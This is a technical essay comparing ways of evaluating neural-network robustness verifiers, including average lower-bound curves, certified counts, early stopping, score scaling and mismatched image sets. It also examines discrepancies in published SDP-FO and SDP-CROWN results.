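| BM and BM-Full (2023) | 10 images × 9 = 90 | BM, BM-Full, LP-Full, CROWN-Ada, Fast-Lip | α,β-CROWN |
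| SDP-CROWN (2025) | 10 images × 9 = 90 | SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN, Lipschitz baseline; LP-All on one network | β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS, LipSDP, BM-Full |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN (2026) | 20 images × 9 = 180 | The full method, two reduced versions, the original SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN | β-CROWN, BICCOS, Lipschitz baseline, the full method with branch and bound |

LP-Full and LP-All are both names for the method that Salman and colleagues called LP-ALL, which solves the best possible triangle relaxation.

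Chiu and Zhang wanted to get past the convex relaxation barrier without solving a full semidefinite program. Their method, BM, limits the program's matrix to a low rank $r$ and writes it as a product of two thin matrices. For a network with $n$ neurons, counting the inputs, this reduces the number of unknowns from about $n^2/2$ to about $nr$, and in their experiments $r$ never had to exceed 10. The smaller problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is not the minimum, and the value there is not a valid lower bound. They therefore compute the bound from the dual problem, where any feasible values give a valid one. BM-Full also uses LP-Full's lower and upper bounds on the hidden neurons.

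One of their examples gives the bounds for a single class pair before averaging. The image is a 1, the wrong class is 7, and the network was adversarially trained. At ρ = 0.5, every verifier in the comparison had a positive bound. At ρ = 1.0, only BM and BM-Full did, and their bounds were still positive at ρ = 1.7. At ρ = 2.0, PGD found an adversarial example.

The averages over 90 class pairs show the same order. The team used three versions of MLP-B from Salman and colleagues: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one with LP-dual training. On all three, the curves of BM and BM-Full lie well above the others and stay close to the attack curve as long as the attack curve is positive. Chiu and Zhang argue that a relaxation only needs to be tight in this range.

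Their appendix shows that the order depends on network depth. On adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, BM becomes loose at six hidden layers and falls below LP-Full at nine. BM-Full stays well above LP-Full at every depth tested. Under the maximum norm, BM's lead over LP-Full is much smaller on the network with LP-dual training than on the other two, as expected for a network trained to suit the triangle relaxation.

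In 2025, Chiu and colleagues repeated the procedure for SDP-CROWN on three networks of increasing size from their Lipschitz-regularised set: the MNIST MLP and the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall and ConvLarge. SDP-CROWN has the highest curve on all three, and the Lipschitz baseline has the second highest. α-CROWN's curve drops quickly, especially on ConvLarge. On the MLP, LP-All's exact linear programs improve on α-CROWN only slightly.

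The baseline's curve has an especially simple shape. Its bound for a class pair is the margin on the unaltered image minus ρ times a constant that depends only on the network and the two classes. The average of such bounds is

$$\text{average unaltered margin} \; - \; \rho \times \text{average constant}$$

so the curve is a straight line, and two numbers determine all of it. On these regularised networks the constants are small, so the line is shallow.

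The 2025 paper also reports the offset $h$ in the linear bounds $g^\top x + h$ that both methods build at each layer, averaged over the layers and the 90 class pairs. For a given slope $g$, a higher offset means a tighter bound. On the two convolutional networks, α-CROWN's offset falls steeply as the radius grows, while SDP-CROWN's does not. α-CROWN's bounds therefore loosen inside the network, in the step that replaces the ReLUs with linear functions. However, offsets are strictly comparable only when the slopes are equal, and each method tunes its own slopes.

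In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues used 20 images instead of ten, which they said was to reduce randomness, and used the curves mainly to find out which parts of their new method matter. They started from the original SDP-CROWN and added three changes in turn:

- free choice of the slopes;
- the tilted shape that follows the layer's own weights;
- tuned scaling factors in the condition that replaces the semidefinite one (the simpler version sets them all to 1).

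On the unregularised networks, each change raises the curve. On the regularised networks, the new method's curve is only slightly above the original's, and the curves for its reduced versions nearly coincide with it. This supports the earlier guess that the freer slopes account for the gain in certified images on those networks. Besides the total gain, which a count could also have shown, the curves show how each change affects the bounds across a range of radii.

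The 2025 and 2026 figures mark the radius at which each curve crosses zero. The 2026 paper calls this the method's average certified radius, but the two are not always equal.

### What the curves leave out

The verifier with the highest curve in these figures is not always the strongest in the paper, because some verifiers have no curve. On the regularised MLP at ρ = 1.0, four of the five verifiers missing from the 2025 curves certified more images than SDP-CROWN. In the 2023 paper's tests with the maximum norm, α,β-CROWN, which also has no curve, certified more images than BM-Full on the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.13 and 0.15.

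Computing time explains some of the gaps, and it is why Chiu and colleagues left LP-All out of the two larger plots. BM-Full needed about 0.3 hours per image on the MLP, so a curve with 20 radii and ten images would take roughly 60 hours. The 2025 paper also presents its curves as a comparison of SDP-CROWN with other verifiers based on convex relaxations, which could explain why the branch-and-bound methods are missing. Those methods also normally stop before their bounds are as tight as they could be, which is a good reason to leave them out unless somebody changes their settings first.

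### Bounds from verifiers that stop early

Branch and bound stops as soon as every piece of the region has a positive bound. The recorded bound is the value it had reached by then, and more splitting might have raised it a lot.

The two-ReLU margin shows how misleading this can be. On $|x| \le 1$, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, so the verifier splits the region once and records 0.1, the true minimum. Adding 0.2 to the margin everywhere raises the true minimum to 0.3 and the triangle relaxation's bound to 0.05. Because that bound is already positive, the verifier records it and stops without splitting. The instance with the larger true minimum therefore gets the lower recorded bound. On that instance, a relaxation that returned 0.2 would look tighter than the verifier's search, which could have proved 0.3 with one split.

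In a plot, the average lower bound of a verifier that stops early could sit only slightly above zero over a range of radii where the verifier could prove a much higher bound. Some incomplete verifiers can stop early too. Dathathri and colleagues point out that SDP-FO can stop once its bound is tight enough, because every step of the solver produces a valid bound.

There are three ways to get comparable numbers:

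- Raise the stopping threshold from zero to a value the bound cannot reach, and give every instance the same time. The search must then also keep pieces with positive bounds. It can safely set a piece aside once that piece's bound exceeds the attack bound, because the minimum must lie elsewhere.
- Leave the program alone and change the question. Subtract a constant $t$ from the margin, which only requires a change to the network's last layer. A certificate for the new margin proves that the original one always exceeds $t$. A binary search over $t$ finds the highest bound the verifier can prove, at the price of several runs per class pair.
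- Replace every positive bound with zero, for all verifiers, before averaging. Early stopping then makes no difference, because it affects only positive bounds. The result measures how far each verifier falls short on the class pairs it fails to certify, and ignores how comfortably it certifies the rest.

If the bound is still negative when the verifier reaches its time limit, the recorded value is the best bound it achieved with that much computation, so it belongs in the average.

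### Sign conventions

Some papers record numbers with the opposite sign. They compute an upper bound on the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, and certify an input when this bound is below zero for every wrong class. Raghunathan and colleagues did this, as did Dathathri and colleagues later and *Cascading Robustness Verification* in 2026.

An upper bound of −2 on the lead is equivalent to a lower bound of 2 on the margin, so changing the sign of every number converts one convention into the other. With upper bounds on the lead, lower curves are better, the attack's curve lies below the verifiers' curves instead of above them, and the worst class is the one with the highest bound.

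The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. In the example with eight bounds of 5 and one of −1, the bounds on the lead are −5 eight times and 1 once. Taking the minimum, as a script written for margins does, would give −5 and wrongly certify the image, because a negative bound on the lead indicates a certificate. At radius zero, a correctly classified image has a positive margin and a negative lead, so the sign there shows which quantity is being reported.

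## When the average lower bound and the certified count disagree

A verifier can have a higher average lower bound than another and still certify fewer instances, as the five-instance example below shows. Each number is the worst-class bound for one image, and the image is certified if that number is positive.

| Verifier | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Median | Certified |
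|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −20 | −3.86 | 0.1 | 4 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 |

A certifies four images and B only one, but B's average lower bound is 4.36 higher because of image 5. Without that image, A's average would be 0.175 and B's −0.125, so both measures would favor A. A's bound of −20 on image 5 outweighs its four positive bounds in the average, but the certified count treats it like any other failure and would be the same if the bound were −0.001.

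Very low bounds distort an average more than very high ones. A lower bound can't exceed the true minimum, which can't exceed the margin on the unaltered image, but a loose bound can be arbitrarily low.

If verifier A's bound were at least as high as verifier B's on every image, A would certify at least as many images and have at least as high an average. The two measures can therefore rank the verifiers in opposite orders only if each verifier has the higher bound on some image. This can't happen with a relaxation and a tightened version of it, such as the triangle linear program and OptC2V, if the arithmetic is exact and both use the same intermediate bounds. It is more likely with linear and semidefinite relaxations, because neither kind is tighter on every instance.

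A is the better choice for someone who only wants certificates, though running both verifiers would certify all five images. B may still be better inside branch and bound. Its bounds for the four images it fails to certify are all within 0.2 of zero, and in the two-ReLU example one split raised the bound from −0.15 to 0.1. Raising a bound of −20 above zero would probably take far more splitting.

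Equal counts can also hide such differences. In the 2026 results of Chiu and colleagues, α-CROWN certifies no images on the regularised MNIST ConvSmall or the larger ConvLarge, both at ρ = 0.3. β-CROWN, using branch and bound with a limit of 150 seconds, certifies 16.5% on ConvSmall but none on ConvLarge. α-CROWN's bounds were probably further below zero on ConvLarge, but size also matters because the search gets through fewer splits in the same time on a larger network.

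### The scale of the scores

Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by 10 makes every class score ten times as large. The same class still scores highest, so the network classifies every input as before. The hidden layers have not changed, so a relaxation of them gives exactly ten times the old bound. No verdict changes, but A's average in the example becomes −38.6 and B's becomes 5.

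Rescaling a network's last layer multiplies both verifiers' average bounds by the same factor, so it preserves their order on that network. It can change the order when results from several networks are pooled. Suppose verifiers A and B have average bounds of 0.5 and 0.2 on one network, and 0.1 and 0.3 on another. With equal weight for each network, A leads by 0.3 to 0.25. Multiplying the second network's last layer by ten leaves its answers unchanged but raises the averages there to 1 and 3, so B leads by 1.6 to 0.75.

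Trained networks differ in the scale of their scores. Ordinary training tends to produce large scores because the usual loss falls as the margins on correctly classified images grow, while a penalty on stretching keeps scores small. By the stretch bound, a margin can fall by at most 0.48 at ρ = 0.3 on the regularised MNIST ConvSmall, and by at most about 240 at half that radius on the normally trained network with the same layers. The real changes are surely much smaller than 240, but an average improvement of 0.2 would be a large gain on the first network and could be negligible on the second.

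Dividing every bound by the network's average unaltered margin removes the effect of rescaling and makes every curve start at 1. Some networks can still be harder to verify than others, so a pooled average would depend on which networks a study includes.

### Where very low bounds come from

When a ReLU's input lies between −a and a, the upper edge of its triangle passes a/2 above the ReLU at zero, so the possible error is proportional to the width of the input range. A larger radius widens the ranges in the first layer. The next layer multiplies the resulting errors by its weights and adds them up, which gives its own ReLUs wider ranges and larger errors.

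*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses gaps of this kind to bound how far a linear relaxation can be from the tightest possible interval around a layer's outputs. The analysis suggests the tightness can depend heavily on the trained network, so the same verifier may have moderate errors on one network and very large errors on another.

In *The Cost of Relaxation*, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) measured how the error grows in an extreme case. They replaced every ReLU with the upper edge of its triangle, using interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds. This turns the entire network into one linear function. They then recorded the largest difference in any output between this function and the original network.

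To test the effect of depth, they generated 30 networks with 1 to 30 hidden layers, one network per depth, and random weights between −1 and 1. With an input radius of 0.025, the average error over 100,000 random inputs grew exponentially with depth. Part of this growth reflects larger outputs in deeper networks, but the error also rose steadily as a share of the output range computed by interval arithmetic.

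The mathematical argument for exponential growth assumes that every weight, multiplied by the slope of its ReLU's upper edge, is at least 1 in absolute value. The random networks don't meet this condition, since their weights and slopes are at most 1. The error presumably still grows because each neuron adds up the errors of up to 100 others.

The radius had a milder effect on the average error, which grew roughly in proportion to it on two small trained networks, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images). The relaxed network's classifications, however, mostly matched the original's up to some radius, which varied by class, and then the share of disagreements rose steeply. From a radius of about 0.5, the two networks disagreed on nearly every input.

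A lower bound can fall steadily, while the verdict switches abruptly from certified to uncertified. An average over networks of different depths, or over a range of radii, can therefore depend mostly on the deepest networks and largest radii, where the verifiers may certify nothing.

These experiments do not show how low a real verifier's bounds would be. They compare outputs, not lower bounds on a margin, and a verifier with tighter intermediate bounds would have smaller errors. Random weights may also behave worse than trained ones. (Papamichail and colleagues call convex relaxations "complete, but unsound", because a relaxation includes outputs that the network can't produce. In the terms used here, a verifier built on such a relaxation is sound but incomplete.)

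### What the zero crossing measures

The radius at which a verifier's average lower bound crosses zero equals the average of its certified radii only under special conditions, although Chiu and colleagues (2026) call it the "average certified radius".

Suppose the bound for instance $i$ is a straight line, $a_i - b_i\rho$, with $a_i$ and $b_i$ positive. The verifier certifies the instance up to the radius $r_i = a_i/b_i$. The average bound is zero at

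$$\rho_0 = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i} = \frac{\sum_i b_i r_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The crossing is therefore a mean of the certified radii, weighted by the slope of each instance's bound.

For example, a verifier might return the lower bounds 10 − 100ρ and 1 − ρ for two instances at perturbation radius ρ. It certifies the first up to radius 0.1 and the second up to radius 1, so the mean certified radius is 0.55. But the average bound crosses zero at ρ = 11/101, or about 0.109. At ρ = 0.5 the average bound is −19.75, although the verifier still certifies one of the two instances.

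The crossing can also overestimate the mean certified radius. With the bounds 100 − 100ρ and 0.1 − ρ, the certified radii are 1 and 0.1, so their mean is again 0.55, but the average bound crosses zero at 0.99. If all the instances have the same margin at ρ = 0, the steepest bounds have the smallest radii, and the crossing is the harmonic mean of the radii, so it never exceeds the ordinary mean.

Real bounds usually curve, but the formula still holds if $b_i$ stands for the average slope of the bound between $r_i$ and the crossing. Two verifiers with identical certified radii can have different crossings if one verifier's bounds fall faster after they turn negative.

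When all the slopes are equal, the average bound crosses zero at exactly the mean of the radii where the individual bounds cross zero. In the last section's worked example, the triangle relaxation's bounds for the two class pairs reach zero at ε = 0.7 and ε = 1.5 and have the same slope between those radii, so their average crosses zero at 1.1. The Lipschitz baseline would behave the same way if it used one constant for every class pair.

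Even then, 1.1 is the mean over class pairs, not images. Both class pairs in that example belong to one image, which the verifier certifies only up to 0.7, where the first bound reaches zero. The curves in the 2026 paper average over all nine wrong classes, so their crossings can overstate an image's certified radius even without any effect from the slopes. The average certified radius is calculated by finding the radius for each image and averaging those.

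### How often the measures disagree in practice

In some published comparisons, the average lower bound and the certified count agree well. In Chiu and Zhang's Euclidean tests, their two methods, BM and BM-Full, had the highest average lower bound curves and also certified the most images at every radius compared.

The results under the maximum norm show whether the size of the gap is also informative. The natural comparison for BM is LP-Full, the best possible triangle relaxation. The table shows how many of 1,000 images each method certified on the adversarially trained network and on the one with LP-dual training.

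| Network | ε | BM | LP-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 760 | 314 |
| Adversarial training | 0.13 | 574 | 46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.15 | 366 | 11 |
| LP-dual training | 0.10 | 828 | 829 |
| LP-dual training | 0.13 | 713 | 689 |
| LP-dual training | 0.15 | 597 | 545 |

Chiu and Zhang attribute the similar certified counts on the network with LP-dual training to the much smaller gap between its average curves, especially for ε between 0.10 and 0.15. The curves and counts mostly agree, but LP-Full certifies one more image at ε = 0.10 even though BM's curve is higher. One image out of 1,000 is weak evidence of a reversal, particularly as the averages come from only ten images. At ε = 0.15, BM certifies 52 more images than LP-Full, so the counts can differ noticeably even when the gap between the curves is small.

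The number of certificates a small improvement adds depends on how many bounds lie just below zero. If a new method raises every worst-class bound by 0.1, the only additional images it certifies are those whose old bounds were between −0.1 and 0, and there may be hundreds of these or none. Chiu and colleagues describe affine-image SDP-CROWN's advantage in average bounds on regularised networks as small. On most of these networks the certified share rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but on the regularised MNIST MLP it rose from 32.5% to 44%.

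A clearer disagreement comes from Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*. A polynomial network has no ReLUs. It multiplies linear functions of the input together, so each output is a polynomial in the pixel values. The team's verifier adds a term to the margin $g$ that makes it convex:

$$g(z) + \alpha \sum_i (z_i - l_i)(z_i - u_i)$$

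Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest allowed values of pixel $i$. (This α is unrelated to the one in α-CROWN.) Each product is zero or negative inside the region, so the new function never exceeds the margin there. If α is large enough, the function is also convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum, which is a valid lower bound on the margin. The verifier then uses branch and bound to tighten this bound.

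The added term can make the bound much looser at large radii. At the centre of the region each product equals −ε², so with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image the bound can be up to 784αε² below the true minimum. For a fixed α, this maximum gap grows with the square of the radius. For polynomials of degree three or more, α may also have to grow with the radius.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the average distance between each method's lower bound and the attack bound on 1,000 MNIST images, for networks of degree 2 to 7. At small radii, for every degree, their method's bounds were much closer to the attack bound than those of interval arithmetic. At large radii on the high-degree networks, interval arithmetic was closer on average.

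Interval arithmetic shows no advantage in the certified counts. It certified 0% of the images for every combination of network and radius in the study, including those for CIFAR-10. On an MNIST network of degree 4 at ε = 0.026, the new verifier certified 92.9%, with a PGD limit of 94.8%.

The counts come from convolutional networks and the averages from simpler ones, so the two measures don't disagree on a single set of instances. The averages also compare single bounds on the whole region, without splitting it. The conflict also matters little in practice. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that PGD easily finds adversarial examples at radii around 0.1, where interval arithmetic can do better. On their degree-4 network at ε = 0.3, the PGD limit is 0%, so no verifier could certify anything. An average over all radii could still have favoured interval arithmetic.

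### Remedies and their costs

Several other measures can reduce these problems. They all use bounds a study has already recorded, so they need almost no extra computing time, but each leaves something out.

The median is the simplest alternative to the average. In the five-image example it is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, which matches the order of the certified counts. With an odd number of images, the median worst-class bound is positive exactly when the verifier certifies more than half of them. If each bound falls as the radius grows, the curve of the median against the radius therefore crosses zero at the median certified radius. Bounds that fall steeply get no extra weight.

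However, the median can stay the same even when a bound improves greatly. If A's bound on image 5 rose from −20 to 0.05, A would certify all five images and its median would still be 0.1. Unlike the difference between two means, the difference between two medians does not measure the difference in typical looseness. The median also still depends on the scale of the scores.

A scatter plot shows every instance. The SDP-FO paper plotted each verifier's bound against the attack bound, but we can also plot A's bound against B's. The four quadrants then show which images both verifiers certify, which only one certifies and which neither does. In the example, four points would lie in the quadrant where only A succeeds and one in the quadrant where only B does, showing that the verifiers complement each other.

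The main drawback is the space the plots take up. Five verifiers form ten pairs, so a full set of plots at 20 radii would have 200 panels. Extreme values are also hard to plot, because an axis long enough to include −20 squeezes the other four points together near zero, while a shorter axis leaves out the point that explains the average.

Another option is to measure how much of the gap between a crude bound and the attack bound a verifier closes. Write $L_0$ for the crude bound, $L_V$ for the verifier's bound and $U$ for the attack bound. The share of the gap closed is

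$$\frac{L_V - L_0}{U - L_0}$$

For the two-ReLU margin on $|x| \le 1$, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.9, the triangle relaxation gives −0.15, and a perfect attack would find the true minimum of 0.1. The triangle relaxation therefore closes 75% of the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes both the gap and the part closed 10 times larger, so the percentage stays the same. Averaging this percentage across networks therefore makes more sense than averaging the bounds.

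The choice of crude bound can still decide the ranking. Suppose the attack bounds in the five-image example are 0.4 for the first four images and 4 for the fifth, and the crude bound for image 5 is −21. If the crude bound for each of the other images is −0.5, A closes 61% of the gap on average and B closes 53%. If it is −1, A closes 68% and B closes 69%. Researchers should therefore choose one crude method in advance and use it throughout. Using one of the compared verifiers as the baseline is risky, because a bound below the baseline gives a negative share with no lower limit. With B as the baseline, A's share on image 5 would be −2,300%.

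A weak attack makes every share look smaller. The ratio also becomes unstable when the crude bound is close to the attack bound, and it is undefined when they are equal.

The last remedy is to compare averages only at radii where the attack bound is positive, which is where Chiu and Zhang want a relaxation to be tight. This would remove the misleading part of the polynomial-network comparison but would not help in the five-image example, where all the attack bounds are positive. The average attack bound can also stay positive after PGD has found adversarial examples for many of the images, as long as the others have large margins.

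A stricter version checks each class pair separately and drops it at the radius where its attack bound turns negative, so a verifier might still certify any pair that remains. But the set shrinks as the radius grows, and removing a pair with a very low bound can raise the average. Points at different radii on the same curve are then averages over different pairs, so verifiers can be compared fairly only at the same radius.

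## Comparing results from different instance sets

Counts and averages can rank two verifiers only if both were run on the same instances. Many published tables compare results from different instances, usually for practical reasons. A slow method may run on 100 images and a fast one on 1,000. Researchers may copy another verifier's result from a paper that used other images, or retrain a network and keep its old name. One team may drop misclassified images that another team keeps. If a verifier runs out of time or memory on the hard instances, its average covers only the easy ones.

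The choice of images affects even a network's ordinary accuracy, which doesn't depend on the verifier. Dathathri and colleagues report an accuracy of 56.4% for CNN-A-Adv-4, one of their CIFAR-10 networks, while Chiu and colleagues (2026) report 60.5% for the same network. All of Chiu and colleagues' percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they used 200 images. The standard error would then be about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of 4.1 points is unsurprising. Many of the gaps between verifiers that papers present as progress are smaller than this difference.

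### Averages over finished instances

Suppose verifiers A and B run on 200 instances, half of them easy and half hard. B never finishes on the hard ones.

| Verifier | Mean bound, 100 easy instances | Mean bound, 100 hard instances | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | no result | 1.5 |

B has the higher mean, although A's bound is better on every instance where both returned one. A's mean is lower only because it includes the hard instances, on which B crashed. If A had crashed on them too, its mean would have been 2.

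B would have the higher mean over all 200 instances only if its bounds on the hard ones averaged above −0.5. Whether they would is unknown, but it seems unlikely, because verifiers tend to run out of time on instances with many unstable ReLUs, where relaxations are also loose.

Certified shares have the same problem. If all the bounds on the easy instances are positive and all of A's bounds on the hard ones are negative, each verifier certifies 100 instances, but that is 100% of the instances B finished and only 50% of those A finished.

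The main results of Chiu and colleagues (2025) are a real example of this. They tested SDP-CROWN on all nine Lipschitz-regularised networks, but BM-Full was too slow for all except the small MNIST MLP. SDP-CROWN's certified accuracy averages 54.2% over the nine networks, and BM-Full's single result is 53%, so SDP-CROWN appears slightly better. On the MLP, however, SDP-CROWN certifies only 32.5%.

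A milder case in the same results involves LipSDP, which uses semidefinite programming to get a tighter bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Its most accurate setting finished on three networks and averages 49.2% there. The crude Lipschitz baseline averages 45.8% over all nine networks, for an apparent gain of 3.4 points. On the three networks that both methods finished, the baseline averages 47.7%, so the gain is only 1.5 points. Chiu and colleagues did not publish these averages, and they marked every missing result with a dash, but someone preparing a summary figure or a survey from their results could easily make this mistake.

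Average running times can also leave out part of the sample. In the 2026 paper, β-CROWN certifies no images on the regularised MNIST ConvLarge and takes 150.00 seconds on average, exactly the time limit. However, 16% of the images were either misclassified or refuted by PGD, which normally takes very little time. Counting these images as zero seconds would lower the average to 126 seconds, so the published average seems to exclude them.

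### Two sets of images in one table

An appendix table in the SDP-FO paper compares SDP-FO with the LP relaxation on five networks. According to its caption, the SDP-FO results come from the first 100 test images and the LP results from the first 1,000. The standard errors below are calculated from the published percentages. For SDP-FO, they assume 100 images in the last three rows and 500 in the first two, where the percentages can't come from 100 images.

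| Network | Dataset and ε | SDP-FO | Standard error | LP | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | MNIST, 0.3 | 43.4% | 2.2 points | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.6% | 2.2 points | 5.8% | 0.7 points |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 40.0% | 4.9 points | 38.9% | 1.5 points |
| CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.0% | 3.8 points | 3.8% | 0.6 points |
| CNN-A-Mix | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 9.0% | 2.9 points | 0.1% | 0.1 points |

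(The three networks called CNN-A-Adv all have different weights. One learned from digits and the other two from photographs, at different training radii.)

The mismatch hardly matters in four of the rows. For example, SDP-FO leads by 14.2 points at 8/255 on CNN-A-Adv, more than three times the combined standard error.

On CNN-A-Adv-4, however, SDP-FO leads by only 1.1 points, and the standard error of its certified percentage is 4.9 points. If the LP relaxation certifies 389 of the first 1,000 images, it could easily certify anywhere from 30 to 48 of the first 100. SDP-FO certified 40 of those 100, so it may have been well ahead of the LP relaxation on them or well behind. This row therefore does not support Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion that SDP-FO does better on every network in the table.

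They could have avoided the problem without any new runs. The first 1,000 images include the first 100, so they already had the LP result for every image on which they ran SDP-FO.

#### Checking the number of images

The caption cannot be entirely right, because 100 images can only give whole-number percentages, and two of the SDP-FO results are 43.4% and 39.6%. These match 217 and 198 certificates out of 500 images, the number the paper used for its main results. The other three SDP-FO percentages are possible with either 100 or 500 images. If the CNN-A-Adv-4 result also comes from 500 images, its standard error falls to 2.2 points, which is still twice the lead.

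If a table gives enough decimals, its percentages can be checked against the stated number of images. With $n$ images, each percentage must be a multiple of $100/n$, apart from rounding. The caption of the paper's main table gives 500 images for everything except figures from earlier work, so all the other percentages should be multiples of 0.2. The LP result for the network trained against a semidefinite bound is 39.5%, which would be 197.5 images. Either this number comes from a different set of images or it is a typo.

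Another problem is that the appendix row for CNN-A-Adv at 2/255 has the same two certified accuracies, 39.6% and 5.8%, as the main table gives for CNN-A-Mix at the same radius. This could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely, because the two networks were trained differently and their ordinary accuracies are 68.7% and 74.2%. Dathathri and colleagues also say that mixed training makes a network harder to verify than purely adversarial training does, so we would expect CNN-A-Adv to have the higher certified accuracies.

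### Figures copied from earlier papers

Researchers understandably copy results for slow methods, because rerunning them can take too long. At up to three GPU-hours per convolutional instance, SDP-FO could need 1,500 GPU-hours for 500 instances on one network. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN reaches higher certified accuracy than SDP-FO in about a thousandth of the time. The choice of images is unlikely to explain such a large difference in speed, but it might explain the difference in accuracy, so a reader needs to know which images were used for each result. If a paper copied SDP-FO's 39.6% and tested its own method on 200 images, the two figures would have standard errors of 2.2 and about 3.5 points, so a lead of five points could be due to chance.

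Copying results can also introduce mistakes. The main SDP-FO table includes results for mixed-integer programming, the exact method, taken from the study by Salman and colleagues. For their adversarially trained MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the table gives a certified accuracy of 34.4%. But Salman and colleagues reported an upper bound of 34.37% on the network's robust error, which means a certified accuracy of 65.6%. It looks as if somebody copied the error without subtracting it from 100%.

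The conversion is correct for the normally trained MLP-B at ε = 0.05, where an error of at most 94.04% became an accuracy of 6.0%, so the other number is even more likely to be a slip.

SDP-FO certifies 79.2% on the adversarially trained network, and correcting the slip reduces its lead over the integer program from 44.8 points to 13.6. SDP-FO is still clearly ahead, even though one result comes from 500 images and the other from the whole MNIST test set.

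Another copied column contains interior-point solver results that Raghunathan and colleagues had published as whole percentages. On the LP-trained network, it lists 80%, compared with 80.2% for SDP-FO, a difference that rounding alone could produce.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues handled copied results more carefully. They took the counts for kPoly and for RefineZono, which combines bound propagation with linear and integer programs, from an earlier paper. They used the same networks and radii as that paper, said which rows they had copied, and warned that the running times might not be comparable.

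One remaining difference was that they set very small values in the convolutional networks to zero before running the two LP-based methods, because their linear programs had numerical trouble on those networks. OptC2V therefore ran on a slightly different network from kPoly on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, where it certified one image fewer. The change is probably too small to affect many images, but it could account for a difference of one. Strictly speaking, OptC2V's certificates are proofs about the altered network, not the original.

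### One network, two attack ceilings

The conflict between the two SDP-CROWN papers is harder to explain. Both papers test the regularised MNIST MLP at ρ = 1.0. The 2026 paper says it took the network directly from the 2025 paper and used the same radii and experimental settings. The image counts in the table are based on an assumed total of 200 images for each paper.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
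| PGD ceiling | 54% (108 images) | 50.5% (101) |
| BM-Full | 53% (106) | not tested |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound | did not exist | 49.5% (99) |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | did not exist | 44% (88) |
| GCP-CROWN | 41% (82) | not tested |
| BICCOS | 38% (76) | 40.5% (81) |
| β-CROWN | 36% (72) | 39% (78) |
| Original SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (65) | 32.5% (65) |
| Lipschitz baseline | 29% (58) | 29% (58) |
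| α-CROWN | 1.5% (3) | 1.5% (3) |

Most of the differences are harmless. β-CROWN and BICCOS had 150 seconds in 2026 instead of 300, but they ran on a much newer GPU, which could explain why they certified a few more images. The ceiling could be lower because a better attack found adversarial examples for seven more images.

The most serious discrepancy involves BM-Full, which certified 106 images in 2025, although the 2026 attack left only 101 that could be robust. If both papers used the same network and images, at least one paper must be wrong, because at least five images have both a proof that no adversarial example exists and an adversarial example.

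#### Possible causes

A different set of weights would resolve the conflict, but the other results make this unlikely. The original SDP-CROWN and α-CROWN certify exactly as many images in both papers, and the network's ordinary accuracy is 79% in both. The running times of these two verifiers changed, so Chiu and colleagues evidently ran them again. (The Lipschitz baseline is weaker evidence. Its percentages and its times are the same in both papers for all nine networks, despite the new GPU, so the team probably copied them.)

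BM-Full may have run on fewer images than the caption states, since 200 images at 0.3 hours each would take about 60 hours. The 53% result could mean 53 of the first 100 images, which would be compatible with a ceiling of 101 out of 200. But nothing in the 2025 paper suggests this.

The two attacks may also have searched different regions. MNIST images are mostly black, and an attack can do more damage if it is allowed to push pixel values below 0, outside the range of real images. Both papers define the region as a Euclidean ball with no limits on pixel values. If the 2025 attack kept pixels between 0 and 1 anyway and the 2026 attack did not, the later ceiling would be lower. This would resolve the conflict only if BM-Full also kept pixels between 0 and 1, because its certificates would not cover the out-of-range inputs that the 2026 attack found. If BM-Full covered the whole ball, as the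 2025 paper defines the region, the conflict remains.

Finally, some of BM-Full's certificates may be false because of a programming or rounding error, or the 2026 attack's successes may include inputs slightly outside the ball.

Seven of the other eight networks have the same ceiling in both papers, and the ceiling for the eighth, ConvDeep, fell by one image. This is weak evidence against a generally stronger attack, which would probably have lowered more of them. The MLP has by far the largest radius in the set, so a difference in how the attacks treat the region would be clearest there. But the cause could equally be a mistake in one row.

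That row of the 2025 results also, oddly, lists an average time of 302 seconds for β-CROWN under a 300-second limit, even though β-CROWN certified 72 images. A verifier stops when it certifies an image, so the average should be well below the limit unless nearly every proof finished close to it. In 2026, β-CROWN averaged 49 seconds on the same network.

Neither paper explains the conflict. The team could settle much of it in seconds by checking that the adversarial examples for the images BM-Full certified lie inside the ball, then running them through the network. If the network misclassifies them, BM-Full's certificates are wrong or apply to something else.

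#### What depends on the answer

The 2026 paper marks 49.5% as the best certified accuracy on the MLP. If BM-Full's 53% is correct, BM-Full certifies seven more images than the new method, whose advantage on this network is then speed, at 8 seconds per image against about 18 minutes. If the 2026 paper's upper bound on certified accuracy is correct, the new method comes within two images of the best possible result. The 2026 paper leaves BM-Full out of its comparison, so someone reading only that paper would not know about this conflict.

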